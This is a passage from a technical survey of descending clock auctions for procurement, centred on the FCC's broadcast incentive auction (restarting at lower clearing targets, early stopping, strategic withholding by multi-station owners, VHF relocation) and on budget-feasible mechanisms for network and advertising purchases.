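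This happened on a large scale in the first stage of the FCC's auction, when the target was 126 MHz. According to Newman and colleagues, the FCC already owed frozen stations more than \$50 billion after the first round. These stations kept their opening offers, so opening offers made up more than half of the \$86 billion total at the end of the stage. The carriers then bid about \$23 billion.

Lower opening offers would have cut these payments, but more owners would have declined to take part, and the FCC might have been unable to meet a high target. The FCC therefore had to open with high prices, and it relied on competition to bring them down.

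### Proposals to cap the offers

In late 2014 the FCC proposed a remedy called dynamic reserve prices. In the early rounds, the offer to a station would have kept falling for a while even after the station no longer fitted in the television band. If the owner refused, the FCC would have put the station on a channel in the cleared part of the band and sold the carriers licences that suffered interference from it, up to a limit. Honest bidding would still have been an obviously dominant strategy for an owner with one station to sell, but the licences with interference would have been worth less to the carriers.

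In *Design of the Reverse Auction in the Broadcast Incentive Auction*, an expert report responding to the FCC's proposals, Cramton, Lopez and colleagues (2015) argued for a simpler "Round Zero Reserve" instead of dynamic reserve prices. Outsiders can't fully check their simulations because they used a private model of station values, based partly on discussions with broadcasters. The FCC eventually dropped dynamic reserve prices.

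The yardstick caps that the auction's designers rejected as too complex would have used bids in competitive regions to limit offers elsewhere. Milgrom and Segal give the theory for a simple case, in which the buyer gains $\pi$ from each item and can do without any of them. The best offer to a remaining seller is then the price $p$ that maximises

$$(\pi - p) \times \Pr(v \le p \mid \text{exits so far}),$$

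where $v$ is the seller's value.

Suppose the buyer gains 20 from a station and knows that sellers' values are spread evenly, either from 0 to 4 or from 0 to 12, with the same range in every region. If the range is 0 to 4, its best offer is 4, which every seller accepts. If the range is 0 to 12, its best offer is 10. When a seller in a competitive region exits at 9, the buyer learns that the range goes up to 12. If ten sellers there have exited, all below 4, the lower range is far more likely, and the buyer can cap its offer at 4 in a region without competition. A seller's own bid doesn't affect its cap, so sellers still have an incentive to bid honestly as long as each owner has only one station.

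Such caps are also hard to use in practice, because the formula assumes that the buyer can do without the item. A cap avoids a guaranteed overpayment but risks losing a seller the buyer needs. If the FCC had capped its offer to a frozen station and the owner had refused, the FCC would have had to accept interference in the cleared band or give up the target.

### Why restarting with a smaller target does harm

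Each time the FCC lowered its target, more channels became available for television. The FCC then raised the clock price again, and any frozen station that could now be given a channel resumed bidding once the price fell back to the level at which it had frozen. Stations that had exited stayed out, so the FCC still had to find channels for them.

The earlier example of six stations, with values falling from 60 for A to 10 for F in steps of 10, shows how those exits can cause trouble. A interferes with B, B with C, and D, E and F with each other. With one channel available, A, C and D therefore exit, B's price freezes at 60, and the prices of E and F freeze at 30. Suppose also that B and C are too close together to use even adjacent channels.

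If the carriers won't cover the bill of 120, the buyer restarts with two channels for television. E and F both fit at first, and they resume bidding when the clock gets back to 30. E exits at 20, which freezes F at 20. B still doesn't fit, because C is already on one of the two channels and B can't use the same channel or the one next to it. If the buyer had started with two channels, B would have exited at 50, before C, and C would have frozen instead.

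| Auction | Buyer takes | Value loss | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel first, then two | B and F | 60 | 80 |
| Two channels from the start | C and F | 50 | 70 |

The high target made it seem impossible to keep B, so C took its place. By the time there was room for B, the buyer had already promised C a channel.

Restarting can also help by luck. Suppose stations A, B, C and D are worth 12, 10, 9 and 8. At the final target, either A and B or A, C and D can stay on air together. An auction that starts at this target releases A and then B, and buys C and D for 20 in total, with a value loss of 17. Suppose that at an earlier, higher target, either B alone or A, C and D together could stay on air. An auction that starts at that target releases A, which freezes B's price at 12, and then releases C and D. B still doesn't fit after the restart, so the buyer pays 12 for a value loss of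 10. The payment and value loss are lower than in the single-stage auction because the first stage happened to prevent the release of B.

### How much the extra stages cost

To find out which effect is larger, Newman and colleagues simulated auctions that started at 126, 114, 108 or 84 MHz and all ended at 84 MHz, the real auction's final target. The auctions that started at 126 MHz went through four stages, as the real one did. The table shows how much worse they did on average than auctions that started at 84 MHz.

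| Value model | Bands | Extra payments | Extra value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | UHF and VHF | 50% | 26% |
| Bid-based | UHF and VHF | 19% | 14% |
| Older | UHF only | about 5% | about 5% |
| Bid-based | UHF only | about 10% | about 10% |

Starting closer to the final target also gave better averages than starting at 126 MHz, even when the first guess was wrong.

These simulations assumed that the FCC would pay whatever it took to keep the cleared band free of television stations, whereas the real rules allowed a few to stay there. When Newman and colleagues allowed this too, four stages still cost 25% more than one under the bid-based model with VHF, and lost 10% more value. In auctions for UHF alone, the gap shrank to about 1%, and auctions with two or three stages did slightly better than those with one. However, the single-stage auctions left the cleanest spectrum. The stations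 remaining in the cleared band had a combined audience of 192 million on average, compared with 206 million after four stages, so part of the harm from extra stages now took the form of lower-quality licences instead of higher costs.

The penalty therefore depends heavily on the setting, but it was large under both value models in the setting closest to the real auction, which included VHF. The simulated owners bid straightforwardly even when they had several options, and no one knows to what extent real owners did the same.

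### What the designers would change

Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, criticise the choice of target. Ausubel was on the design team, and the company all three worked with wrote the auction software. They consider the auction a success but concede it could have been much shorter. It took 372 rounds over a year, and they think a first target of 84 MHz would very likely have ended it in a single stage.

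They also argue that the high first target distorted the carriers' bidding. The FCC published the cost of the first stage before the carriers bid, and it was far above any estimate of what they would pay, so they could expect the stage to fail. Under the auction's rules, a bidder that stopped bidding lost the right to bid later, so carriers had a reason to keep bidding even if they didn't want the licences. If many did so, the first-stage total of about \$23 billion is weak evidence of what 126 MHz was worth to them.

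Ausubel and colleagues suggest two changes. The first is to set a limit for each target above what anyone expects the carriers to pay, such as \$60 billion for 126 MHz. If the total owed to frozen stations passed the limit, the FCC would move straight to a lower target without asking the carriers to bid. The second is to skip inefficient targets. Channel 37 is reserved for radio astronomy, so clearing more than 84 MHz meant going past it and leaving unused gaps on either side. Moving from 84 to 108 MHz would have taken 24 MHz from television to create one more 10 MHz block of licences. Skipping 108 MHz would have saved about 53 rounds.

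Clearing 108 MHz would have cost \$40.31 billion, compared with \$10.05 billion for 84 MHz. The \$30 billion difference is more than the carriers bid for all seven blocks they bought, so they would not have covered the price of an eighth. Ausubel and colleagues conclude from this that the auction cleared the efficient amount. But the difference in payments doesn't establish that the stations' owners valued what they would have given up at more than the eighth block was worth, because payments can be far above what stations are worth to their owners, especially when many stations freeze at or near their opening offers.

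### Stopping the reverse auction early

Newman and colleagues propose a more exact version of the spending limit, called early stopping. For each target, the carriers bid first. The buyer then runs the reverse auction and stops it as soon as the total owed to frozen stations exceeds the carriers' bids. Because the auction stops early, fewer stations have exited when the buyer moves to the next target.

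In the six-station example, suppose the carriers offer 55 for the two channels that the first target would clear. A exits at 60 and B freezes at 60, which is already too expensive, so the buyer stops. C is still active. With two channels for television, B exits at 50 and the auction ends with the same purchases and prices as if it had started at the right target. (The carriers would then have to bid at least 70 for the one channel on sale.)

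The first reverse stage of the real auction took a month. This rule would have ended it during the first round, when the FCC already owed more than \$50 billion.

In simulations of the UHF band alone, early stopping raised average payments and value loss by no more than about 1% compared with auctions that used the right target from the start. Compared with the FCC's procedure, it cleared spectrum for an average of 0.50 more mobile licences under the bid-based model and 0.22 more under the older one, in 30% and 76% as many rounds, respectively.

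These results depend on a rough model of what the carriers would pay. Newman and colleagues had one real total for each of the four targets. They fitted a curve to the first three and scaled it to match the fourth. For a given model of station values, they used the same carrier bids in every simulation. Under the older model, the simulated stations were so cheap that the auctions nearly always ended in the first stage, so the researchers halved the carriers' bids to make the test informative.

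They also lacked the computing time to test early stopping with VHF included. Restarting had cost 19% to 50% more in that case, so it is unknown whether early stopping would remove the largest losses. Early stopping can also do worse than the FCC's procedure in particular cases, because the later exits it prevents are sometimes good ones.

If the carriers bid first, the FCC couldn't end a forward stage early, as it could in the real auction once bidding had settled in the largest markets and the total was clearly too low. It wouldn't know what total it needed, so it would have to let the bidding finish. Newman and colleagues did not work out how much of the time saved this would use up. The original plan was to run both auctions in parallel, but the FCC didn't have enough staff.

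## What happens when sellers own several items or have several options?

Honest bidding is the best strategy in a clock auction for an owner with one station whose only decision is whether to sell it. In the FCC's auction, many owners had several stations, and the owner of a UHF station could also accept a smaller payment to move it to the VHF band instead of taking it off the air. Both situations gave owners reasons to bid strategically, but the simulations described so far assumed honest bidding.

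### Withholding one station to sell another for more

Suppose four stations, A to D, all interfere with one another and two channels remain, so the buyer needs two of the stations. Their values, in millions of dollars, are 50, 30, 20 and 10, and all scores are equal. If everyone bids honestly, A exits at 50 and B at 30, and the prices of C and D freeze at 30 each.

Suppose one company owns both C and D. If it bids honestly, it makes a profit of 10 on C and 20 on D. If it keeps C out of the auction, C occupies one channel from the start and A takes the other when it exits at 50. The prices for B and D then freeze at 50. The company earns nothing on C but 40 on D, so its total profit rises from 30 to 40. B's owner, who bid honestly, makes 20. The buyer pays 100 instead of 60 and takes B off the air instead of the less valuable C.

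Economists call this supply reduction. Milgrom and Segal prove that honest bidding is obviously dominant only for single-minded sellers, and the proof relies on such a seller earning nothing if it exits. The company here earns more on D because C stays out.

Withholding a station is profitable when the extra profit on the station sold exceeds the profit given up on the other. Here the company gains 20 on D and gives up 10 on C. If A were worth 35 instead of 50, the company would gain only 5 on D and would do better to sell both. A rise in the clock price also adds more dollars to the payment for a station with a higher score, so an owner gains most by withholding a high-value station with a low score and selling a low-value one with a high score.

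VCG has the same weakness if the buyer prices each station as a separate seller, but not if the company can bid on packages and the buyer prices the company as a whole. Without the company, the buyer would have to take A and B, which are worth 80, so VCG pays the company 80 for C and D.

| Auction | Company offers | Buyer takes | Value loss | Buyer pays | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
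| Clock | C and D | C, D | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Clock | D only | B, D | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| VCG with package bids | C and D | C, D | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| VCG with package bids | D only | B, D | 40 | 100 | 40 |

An owner's profit under this version of VCG equals the amount by which its offers lower the total value loss, so offering fewer stations never helps it. The buyer pays 80, compared with the 60 it would pay honest bidders in a clock auction. The buyer must still solve the optimisation problems exactly, and it needs a ceiling price for any owner it can't do without. The more stations an owner has in the same place, the more likely it is that the buyer can't do without that owner. Two owners could still raise each other's payments by underbidding together.

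### What withholding could have cost the FCC

In *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (final version 2025), Doraszelski, Seim, Sinkinson and Wang estimated how withholding affected the FCC's auction. They began with three investment firms, LocusPoint, NRJ and OTA, which bought 48 UHF stations for about \$380 million between 2011 and 2015. NRJ bought four in the Los Angeles market, and OTA bought 11 in the Pittsburgh market.

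The firms sold 19 of the 48 stations in the auction for about \$1.1 billion. They soon sold another 26 to other buyers, at a loss. The economists argue that firms that only hoped to resell stations to the FCC would not have ended up this way, whereas firms withholding some stations to raise the price of others might have. This evidence is weak because the actual figure of 19 fits both of their simulations, in which the three firms sell about 18.7 stations if everyone bids honestly and 18.5 if owners withhold strategically.

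The investors also account for little of the shared ownership. Of the 1,670 UHF stations in the study, 1,368 belonged to owners with more than one station, and most of these chains were much older than the plan for an auction. For withholding within a single market, the relevant stations are the 498 that shared an owner with another station in the same market.

To measure the effect on payments, the economists drew 100 sets of station values from their model. They assumed that owners know one another's values, that an owner with several stations in a market either bids honestly on each one or withholds it, and that everyone else bids honestly. For each market, they simulated a simplified regional auction for every combination of choices and kept the combinations in which no owner could gain by changing its own choices. This took more than five million simulated auctions for a single clearing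 target. The table gives the average national payments, in billions of dollars. Its last column shows the effect of a rule the economists propose.

| Clearing target | Everyone bids honestly | Owners may withhold | Owners may withhold, under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | 15.8 | 22.5 (42.4% more) | 16.5 (4.6% more) |
| 84 MHz | 2.5 | 2.8 (13.5% more) | 2.6 (3.9% more) |

Withholding raises payments less at the lower target, where the FCC needs fewer stations and the next rival's value is usually only a little higher. Many markets have more than one stable combination of choices. At 84 MHz, payments rise by about 8% if each market ends up at its cheapest combination and 19% if each ends up at its most expensive.

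In one Philadelphia case at the 126 MHz target, the FCC pays \$1.00 billion for 17 stations under honest bidding, including two that belong to NRJ. If NRJ withholds the smaller one, it gives up a profit of \$40.6 million there but earns \$51.8 million more on the other. NRJ gains \$11 million, while the FCC pays \$539 million more because the prices of other owners' stations also freeze at higher levels.

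At 84 MHz, owners need to withhold only about 29 of the 498 stations on average to produce the higher payments. Owners with just one station in a market never withhold in the model, but they receive 12.9% more, almost as much as the 14.5% for the others.

Withholding barely changes the total value of the stations the FCC buys, so within a given target it mostly moves money from the government to station owners. It could also have reduced the amount of spectrum cleared, but probably didn't. At 108 MHz, the stations' prices totaled \$40.3 billion and the carriers offered \$19.7 billion. Even if withholding had inflated the stations' total by 42%, honest bidding would have lowered it only to about \$28 billion, still more than the carriers offered.

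The model predicts payments of \$2.8 billion at 84 MHz, far below the \$10.05 billion the FCC paid. This is partly because the model assumes that every eligible station takes part, whereas only 54% did. When Doraszelski and colleagues simulated the auction with the real participants, payments rose to \$4.8 billion and the increase due to withholding fell from 13.5% to 9.8%. If withholding raised the FCC's actual payments by 10% to 13.5%, it cost the FCC roughly \$1 billion.

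The true effect could be larger, since the simulations leave out owners who withhold a station in one market to raise prices in a neighbouring one. Letting NRJ do this with a single station in Harrisburg, which neighbours Philadelphia, raised Philadelphia payments by 6.3%. The effect could also be smaller, because real owners had to guess one another's values and could lose a profitable sale by guessing wrong. The estimated values are too imprecise to tell whether any particular owner withheld a station to raise prices.

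### A limit on what owners may withhold

Under the proposed rule, an owner that withholds a station must also withhold all its stations with higher scores. In the Philadelphia case, the station that NRJ sells has the higher score, so NRJ couldn't withhold only the other one. In simulations, the rule removes 71% of the increase in payments at 84 MHz and 89% at 126 MHz.

The rule would also affect an honest owner who wanted to sell a large station but keep a small one worth more than the FCC's opening offer, because the owner would have to keep both. This could happen fairly often, because the correlation between score and value in the model is only 0.39. Some owners might then decline to take part, leaving the FCC with fewer sellers. The economists also set aside the question of whether the FCC could legally impose such a rule.

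The rule also has a loophole. The simulated owners can only withhold a station or bid honestly, but a real owner could enter the small station and exit after the first price cut, which would have nearly the same effect as withholding it. To close the loophole, the rule would have to cover early exits too, and it would then interfere with a larger number of honest bids.

Another remedy is to make stations easier to replace. The FCC allowed a station to lose at most 0.5% of its audience to new interference. In simulations of Philadelphia, raising this limit to 2% or 10% lowered both what the FCC paid and how much withholding added to it. The higher limits would have hurt broadcasters, as their signals would have reached fewer viewers.

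### Moving to another band instead of going off air

The FCC needed to clear only UHF channels, but it also bought from VHF stations, which enlarged the pool of eligible stations by about 20%. It let UHF stations move into the upper part of the VHF band (channels 7 to 13) or the less desirable lower part (channels 2 to 6), so it could free a UHF channel without paying the station's owner to go off the air.

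Newman and colleagues explain the pricing with an ideal case of three stations that have the same audience, one in each band, where each could take over another's channel. The FCC's opening offers for going off the air were 60% as high for an upper VHF station as for a comparable UHF station, and 25% as high for a lower VHF station. If the UHF station's offer is 100, there are four ways to free its channel, and each costs the FCC 100:

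- The UHF station goes off the air for 100.
- The UHF station moves to lower VHF for 75, and the station there goes off the air for 25.
- The UHF station moves to upper VHF for 40, and the station there goes off the air for 60.
- The UHF station moves to upper VHF for 40, the station there moves to lower VHF for 35, and the lower VHF station goes off the air for 25.

Each round, the offer for going off the air dropped by the clock's full step, and the offer for moving dropped by a fraction of that step. The fraction was smaller when the VHF band had more room.

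With more than one option, an owner had to think about timing. It could switch from going off the air to a VHF channel, but it couldn't switch back, and VHF channels could run out. Suppose a station is worth 90 to its owner on UHF and 60 on upper VHF, and the FCC offers 100 for going off the air or 38 for moving. Moving would give the owner 98 in all, so going off the air looks better. In the next round, the offers fall to 94 and 36, and moving now looks better, by 96 to 94. But another station has taken the last upper VHF channel, so the bid to move fails. The owner should have moved a round earlier, but it could have foreseen this only by guessing what its rivals would do.

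Failures like this were common in the real auction. Only 52% of bids to move to lower VHF and 13% of bids to move to upper VHF succeeded. An owner bidding to move also had to name a fallback, either to exit or to repeat its previous choice.

Nobody knows an equilibrium strategy for this auction, so Newman and colleagues had their simulated owners pick whichever option was worth most to them at the current offers. Leaving out the VHF band raised average payments by 23% under the older model of station values and by 32% under the model based on the FCC's released bids. Value loss rose by 5% and 12%, respectively.

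For those results, the researchers assumed that a UHF station loses about a third of its value by moving to upper VHF and two thirds by moving to lower VHF. Under the bid-based model, the option to move to VHF reduced the FCC's payments by 22% on average, and by 14% to 26% when the researchers varied these fractions. The reduction was largest when they assumed that stations lost little value by moving.

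The simulations are good evidence for offering the option, even though it meant bidding was no longer simple. They don't show how much of the saving would remain if owners moved early to secure a channel, or avoided VHF bids because so many of them failed. The saving is large enough that moderate mistakes by owners probably would not have eliminated it.

### Auctions designed for sellers with several choices

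Kazumori's *Simultaneous Deferred Acceptance Auctions for Spectrum Reallocation* (2018) proposes a way to restore truthful bidding for stations with several options. According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's conference programme *Auctions* (2019), sellers make an offer for each option, and the buyer runs a separate auction with threshold prices for each one. The buyer gives each seller the option that is most profitable for that seller.

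In the last example, if the threshold prices were 94 for going off the air and 36 for moving, the station would move, for a total of 96. Its own bids can't change those prices, so it does best to report its true values and let the buyer pick. But a station that switches options may no longer fit with the others. Kazumori handles this with a supplementary phase, in which sellers make further offers and the buyer doesn't have to recheck the interference rules. The mechanism can also be run as a set of clock auctions.

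Kazumori describes the result as nearly optimal, but the published outline gives no figure for the value lost. The proposal also covers only a single station with several options, so it doesn't stop an owner of several stations from withholding one.

In some clock auctions, honest bidding is the best response for an owner of several items as long as the others bid honestly. In the design by the economist Lawrence Ausubel, sellers lock in sales one at a time. The company that owned C and D would lock in one sale at 50, when A exits, because B alone can't then meet the buyer's need for two stations. It would lock in the second at 30, when B exits. Its total of 80 is the same as under VCG with package bids, and it has no reason to withhold C. But Milgrom and Segal note that auctions of this kind apply where sellers are substitutes, which makes the computation easy and the outcome the same as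 VCG's. The sellers in the television purchase were not substitutes.

For problems with hard computation, Milgrom and Segal list three other approaches:

- Bidders take turns choosing what they want at prices that don't depend on their own bids.
- The mechanism uses random choices, and honesty gives the highest profit on average but not in every case.
- The mechanism doesn't single out one best strategy, but it guarantees a reasonable result as long as nobody uses a strategy that is clearly worse than another.

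The guarantees of all three weaken as the number of items grows, so Milgrom and Segal doubt that they would have worked well for the FCC. A mechanism that also had to be obviously strategy-proof would be subject to the limit that Ron and Schoepflin report for sales of several items.

The FCC's advisers accepted the problem. Milgrom and Segal explain that the auction's success depended on attracting hundreds of small broadcasters, few of whom would hire expensive consultants. Most had at most one station to sell in any market and would consider only one option, so the clock auction was simple for them. The investors' purchases became a serious concern only after most of the design was finished.

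Consistent with this emphasis on small owners, 54% of independently owned stations in the continental United States took part, compared with 40% of stations in chains. Withholding would also lower the figure for chains, but so would large broadcasting companies' reluctance to sell at all, which several had expressed before the auction.

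## Do the results hold in other kinds of procurement?

The television purchase was unusual because even a single feasibility check was a hard problem. Other buyers have easier checks, a fixed budget, or a choice about how much to buy, and these differences change how well a clock auction performs and what it should be compared with.

### Connecting places on a map

The problem of connecting every town on a map by cable has a matroid structure, as in the earlier example of four towns, so a clock auction with equal scores finds the cheapest set of cables. The problem becomes NP-hard when some points on the map are optional. For example, a telecoms firm might need to connect three towns and be able to route its cables through a junction where it has no customers. Finding the cheapest set of cables that connects the required points is known as the Steiner tree problem.

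The feasibility check is still easy because a computer only has to start at one town, follow the cables that would remain, and test whether they reach all the other towns. Time-outs therefore don't affect the result, and any value the auction loses comes from releasing sellers one at a time.

Suppose each of the three towns has a cable to the junction, and each pair of towns has a direct cable between them. The company can buy the three junction cables or two of the direct ones. The table compares VCG with two clock auctions, one that scores all cables equally and one that scores direct cables 1.5 and junction cables 1.

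| Value of each junction cable | Value of each direct cable | VCG | Clock, equal scores | Clock, direct cables scored 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | Junction, loses 15, pays 24 | Junction, loses 15, pays 27 | Junction, loses 15, pays 18 |
| 7 | 9 | Direct, loses 18, pays 18 | Junction, loses 21, pays 27 | Direct, loses 18, pays 18 |

With equal scores, the direct cables exit first in both rows because each is worth more than a junction cable. This is a mistake in the second row, where two direct cables at 9 cost less than three junction cables at 7. A score of 1.5 corrects it because three junction cables can replace two direct ones. On a real map, how many cables one route can replace varies from place to place, so no simple score is right everywhere.

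In *Strategyproof Auction Mechanisms for Network Procurement*, Bichler, Hao, Littmann and Waldherr (2020) simulated this kind of purchase, comparing several clock auctions they designed with VCG and with truthful sealed-bid auctions built on approximation algorithms. VCG took impractically long even on medium-sized networks. The clock auctions matched the best of the sealed-bid approximations on average, but only if they were carefully designed, and their worst-case guarantees are much weaker. The television result therefore broadly holds for a second NP-hard purchase, and the choice of scores again matters a great deal.

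### Getting the most for a fixed budget

Some buyers have a budget to spend but no fixed need to meet. For example, an advertiser with \$100 may want to pay people to spread a message to as many readers as possible. Let $f(S)$ be the value of hiring the set of people $S$, $c_i$ person $i$'s private cost, and $B$ the budget. An outcome is feasible if the total payments are at most $B$.

VCG doesn't fit this problem, because it chooses the winners first and its payments can then come to any amount. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010), the paper by Singer that introduced the problem, says that the variants of VCG don't apply either. The usual benchmark is the best set that a buyer could afford if it knew every cost and paid no more than that:

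$$\text{OPT} = \max\Big\{ f(S) : \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le B \Big\}$$

Comparing an auction with OPT is more demanding than comparing it with VCG, since VCG also has to leave sellers a profit. An auction has a factor of 4 if it always gets at least a quarter of OPT.

Singer showed that if the buyer's values can take any form, the budget can make every truthful auction arbitrarily bad. Most later work assumes that values are submodular, meaning that a seller adds less value when the buyer already has more. The advertiser's values are submodular because a second person's readers may overlap with the first's.

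Even with unlimited computing power, no truthful auction can always reach the benchmark, OPT. Suppose the budget is 10 and two sellers are worth 1 each to the buyer. If their costs are 9 and 1, the buyer could afford both at cost, so a deterministic auction that always gets more than half of OPT has to buy from both. The same is true if the costs are 1 and 9. If both costs are 1, either seller would still have won with a bid of 9, so a truthful auction has to pay each of them at least 9. The total of 18 exceeds the budget, so no deterministic truthful auction can always get more than half of OPT. Chen, Gravin and Lu (2010) proved in *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms* that no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee an approximation factor below $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41, and no randomised one can guarantee a factor below 2.

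### One offer per seller

A clock auction can stay within a budget by lowering its offers until the total fits, as described earlier, but that alone doesn't guarantee good value. The simplest auction that does comes from Han, Wu and colleagues, in *Triple Eagle*, published in 2023. It sets aside the seller with the highest value on its own, then goes through the others in any order and makes each a single offer of

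$$p_i = B \times \frac{\text{value that } i \text{ adds}}{f(A) + \alpha f^*},$$

where $A$ is the set of sellers who have accepted so far, $f^*$ is the value of the seller set aside, and $\alpha$ is about 2.3. Offers become less generous as the buyer collects more value.

Suppose the advertiser can hire Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan, who reach 8, 8, 7 and 10 thousand readers. Two thousand of Ben's readers also follow Ana, and one thousand of Dan's also follow Cara. Dan has the largest audience, so $f^* = 10$ and $\alpha f^* = 23$.

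| Seller | Readers added (thousands) | Cost (\$) | Offer (\$) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 20 | 34.78 | accepts |
| Ben | 6 | 25 | 19.35 | refuses |
| Cara | 7 | 15 | 22.58 | accepts |
| Dan | 9 | 20 | 23.68 | accepts |

The advertiser reaches 24,000 readers for about \$81. The four costs total \$80, so a buyer who knew them could have hired everyone and reached 30,000. The auction's factor here is 30,000/24,000 = 1.25.

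If the payments had exceeded \$100, the auction would have released sellers in the order they accepted, starting with Ana, until the rest fitted the budget. The earliest sellers add the fewest readers per dollar. Ana adds 230 and Dan adds 380.

If the first group of sellers had together been worth less than Dan, the auction would have chosen at random between two options. About 54% of the time, it would have offered Dan the whole budget and hired nobody else. Otherwise, it would have kept the first group and offered Dan whatever money was left. This covers the case in which one expensive seller accounts for most of the value.

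The guarantee follows from what a refusal reveals. Ben refused, so his cost exceeds his offer, which means that

$$\text{value Ben adds} < \frac{c_{\text{Ben}}}{B}\,\big(f(A) + \alpha f^*\big).$$

The same is true of every seller in the best affordable set who refused. Their costs add up to at most $B$, so together they would have added at most $f(A) + \alpha f^*$ to what the auction collected. Hence

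$$\text{OPT} \le 2 f(A) + \alpha f^*.$$

If the accepted sellers are worth at least $f^*$ and their payments fit the budget, the factor is at most $2 + \alpha \approx 4.3$. Han and colleagues chose $\alpha$ so that the same bound holds when the auction has to release sellers.

Honest answers are an obviously dominant strategy, because a seller gets one offer and can't influence it. The auction differs from posting prices because the buyer may still release a seller who accepts, and that freedom seems valuable. *Repeated Descent* (Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias, 2026) studies a buyer who meets sellers one by one in random order and must keep everyone who accepts. Its factor for submodular values is 1,046, at least 200 times better than the previous best.

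### How the guarantees improved

The table traces the factors for submodular values where an extra seller never lowers the total.

| Auction | Format | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer (2010) | Sealed bids | – | over 100 |
| Chen and colleagues (2010) | Sealed bids | 8.34 | 7.91 |
| *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (2021) | Clock | 4.75 | – |
| Han and colleagues (2023) | Clock | 4.45 | 4.3 |
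| Han and Lu (2025) | Clock | 3.798 | – |
| Proven limit for any truthful auction | Any | 2.41 | 2 |

Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) report in *Compensation Design* that the latest improvement, a factor of 3.798, comes from Han and Lu's *Improved Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Valuations*. Charalampopoulos and his co-authors still list 4.45 and 4.3 as the best factors known.

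The most recent gains have all come from clock auctions. The best deterministic one now has a better guarantee than any known truthful sealed-bid auction that runs in reasonable time for these values. Still, a factor of 3.798 means the buyer is guaranteed only 26% of the benchmark. Most of the shortfall seems to come from private costs, since a fast algorithm that is given the costs can guarantee 63%.

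The buyer can do better by giving up truthfulness. Anagnostides and colleagues propose paying each person who takes part

$$B \times \frac{\text{value lost if that person left}}{\text{total value}},$$

and letting people decide for themselves whether to join. If every cost is a small share of the budget, any stable outcome has a factor of about 2. A version that sometimes gives the whole budget to one person has a factor of 3 without that assumption. But each person has to predict who else will join, and finding a stable outcome can be computationally hard. In *Triple Eagle*, Ben only had to compare \$19.35 with his cost.

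### Buying only what is worth its cost

A company may have no strict budget but want to buy only where the benefit exceeds the cost. Its natural goal is then to maximise $f(S) - \sum_{i \in S} c_i$. VCG applies here too and finds the best set exactly.

With submodular values, the buyer also never pays more under VCG than the purchase is worth. VCG pays each winner at most the value the buyer would lose without that winner, and with diminishing returns these amounts add up to at most $f(S)$. The high VCG payments in the three-station example came from complements, which submodular values exclude.

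Deng, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization*, consider markets with thousands of sellers, where in their view VCG requires too much computation. They instead turn fast approximation algorithms into truthful auctions.

Suppose seller X can do a whole job worth 100 at a cost of 60, while Y and Z can each do half of it at a cost of 15. The best choice is Y and Z, for a net value of 70. An algorithm that always adds the seller with the largest net gain starts with X, which gains 40 against 35 for Y or Z, and then has no use for the others. The "distorted greedy" algorithm avoids this by discounting value in the early rounds. With $n$ sellers, it multiplies the value that a seller adds in round $k$ by

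$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The multiplier is 0.44 in the first of three rounds, so X scores 44 − 60 = −16 and Y scores 22 − 15 = 7. The algorithm selects Y and then Z.

The approximation algorithm finds the right sellers here, but a truthful auction built on it pays each winner its threshold price. Y and Z would each still win with any bid up to 50, so the buyer pays 100 and keeps nothing. VCG would pay them 45 each and leave the buyer 10.

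Guarantees for this goal are weaker than they look, because no fast algorithm can promise a fixed share of the net value. Instead, distorted greedy's net value is at least

$$(1 - e^{-\beta})\, f(\text{best set}) - \beta\, c(\text{best set}),$$

apart from a small error term. Earlier work proved this for $\beta = 1$, and Deng and colleagues proved that it holds for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1 at once. The difference matters when margins are thin. If the best set is worth 100 and costs 70, setting $\beta = 1$ gives 63 − 70, which promises nothing. Setting $\beta = 0.36$ promises about 5, although the best set would yield 30.

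Deng and colleagues also study a buyer who uses falling prices instead of sealed bids. In their worst case, an adversary decides whose price falls next. The buyer wants a seller only if the seller adds value of more than twice its price. The net value is then at least half the best set's value, minus that set's full cost. For Y and Z, that guarantee is 50 − 30 = 20, compared with 33 for distorted greedy at $\beta = 1$ and an optimum of 70.

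If the buyer instead works out exactly which sellers it wants at each set of prices, the result can be arbitrarily bad. Nobody knows whether some other descending auction could guarantee more than half. Proving that none can would settle a long-standing open question about buyers who meet sellers one at a time.

Deng and colleagues tested several of these auctions on public data with thousands of sellers, comparing net value and running time. Their setting has no budget limit, which Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions*, add in the form of a descending clock auction. The auction offers every seller the whole budget at first, then makes offers of

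$$\frac{\text{value the seller adds}}{3 + \rho/B},$$

where $\rho$ is a target for the buyer's surplus that starts near zero and grows by a factor of about 2.2 each round. When adding a seller would take the surplus past the target, the auction holds that seller's price for the moment, raises the target and starts a new round with the others.

With a budget of 60, X refuses an offer of about 33. Y and Z accept offers of nearly 17, and the auction holds first one and then the other as the target rises. Once the target passes 20, an offer falls below 15 and the seller who receives it leaves. The auction ends with one seller and a net value of 35, half the optimum, even though the budget would easily have covered both Y and Z.

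The formula never offers a seller more than a third of the value that seller adds, so this auction suits purchases with very large margins. The guarantee also requires large margins. The auction's net value is at least 0.0877 times the best set's value, minus that set's cost, and this bound is positive only if the best set is worth more than 11 times what it costs. If extra sellers can lower the total value, the multiplier drops to 0.0328 and the ratio has to be above 30.

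Cui and colleagues simulated an advertiser that pays users on three social networks of 77,360 to 265,214 people. At each budget, their auction's net value was between 1.22 and 26.41 times that of the best rival, and 4.49 times on average. The rivals were Deng and colleagues' auctions, stopped when the budget ran out. Those auctions were designed for a buyer with no budget limit, so the comparison shows the value of planning for the budget from the start, but not how close either design comes to the optimum.

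### Subsidies for rural broadband

The FCC has also used descending auctions to decide which companies receive subsidies for bringing internet service to rural areas. It needs at most one provider in each area, and its main constraint is its budget.

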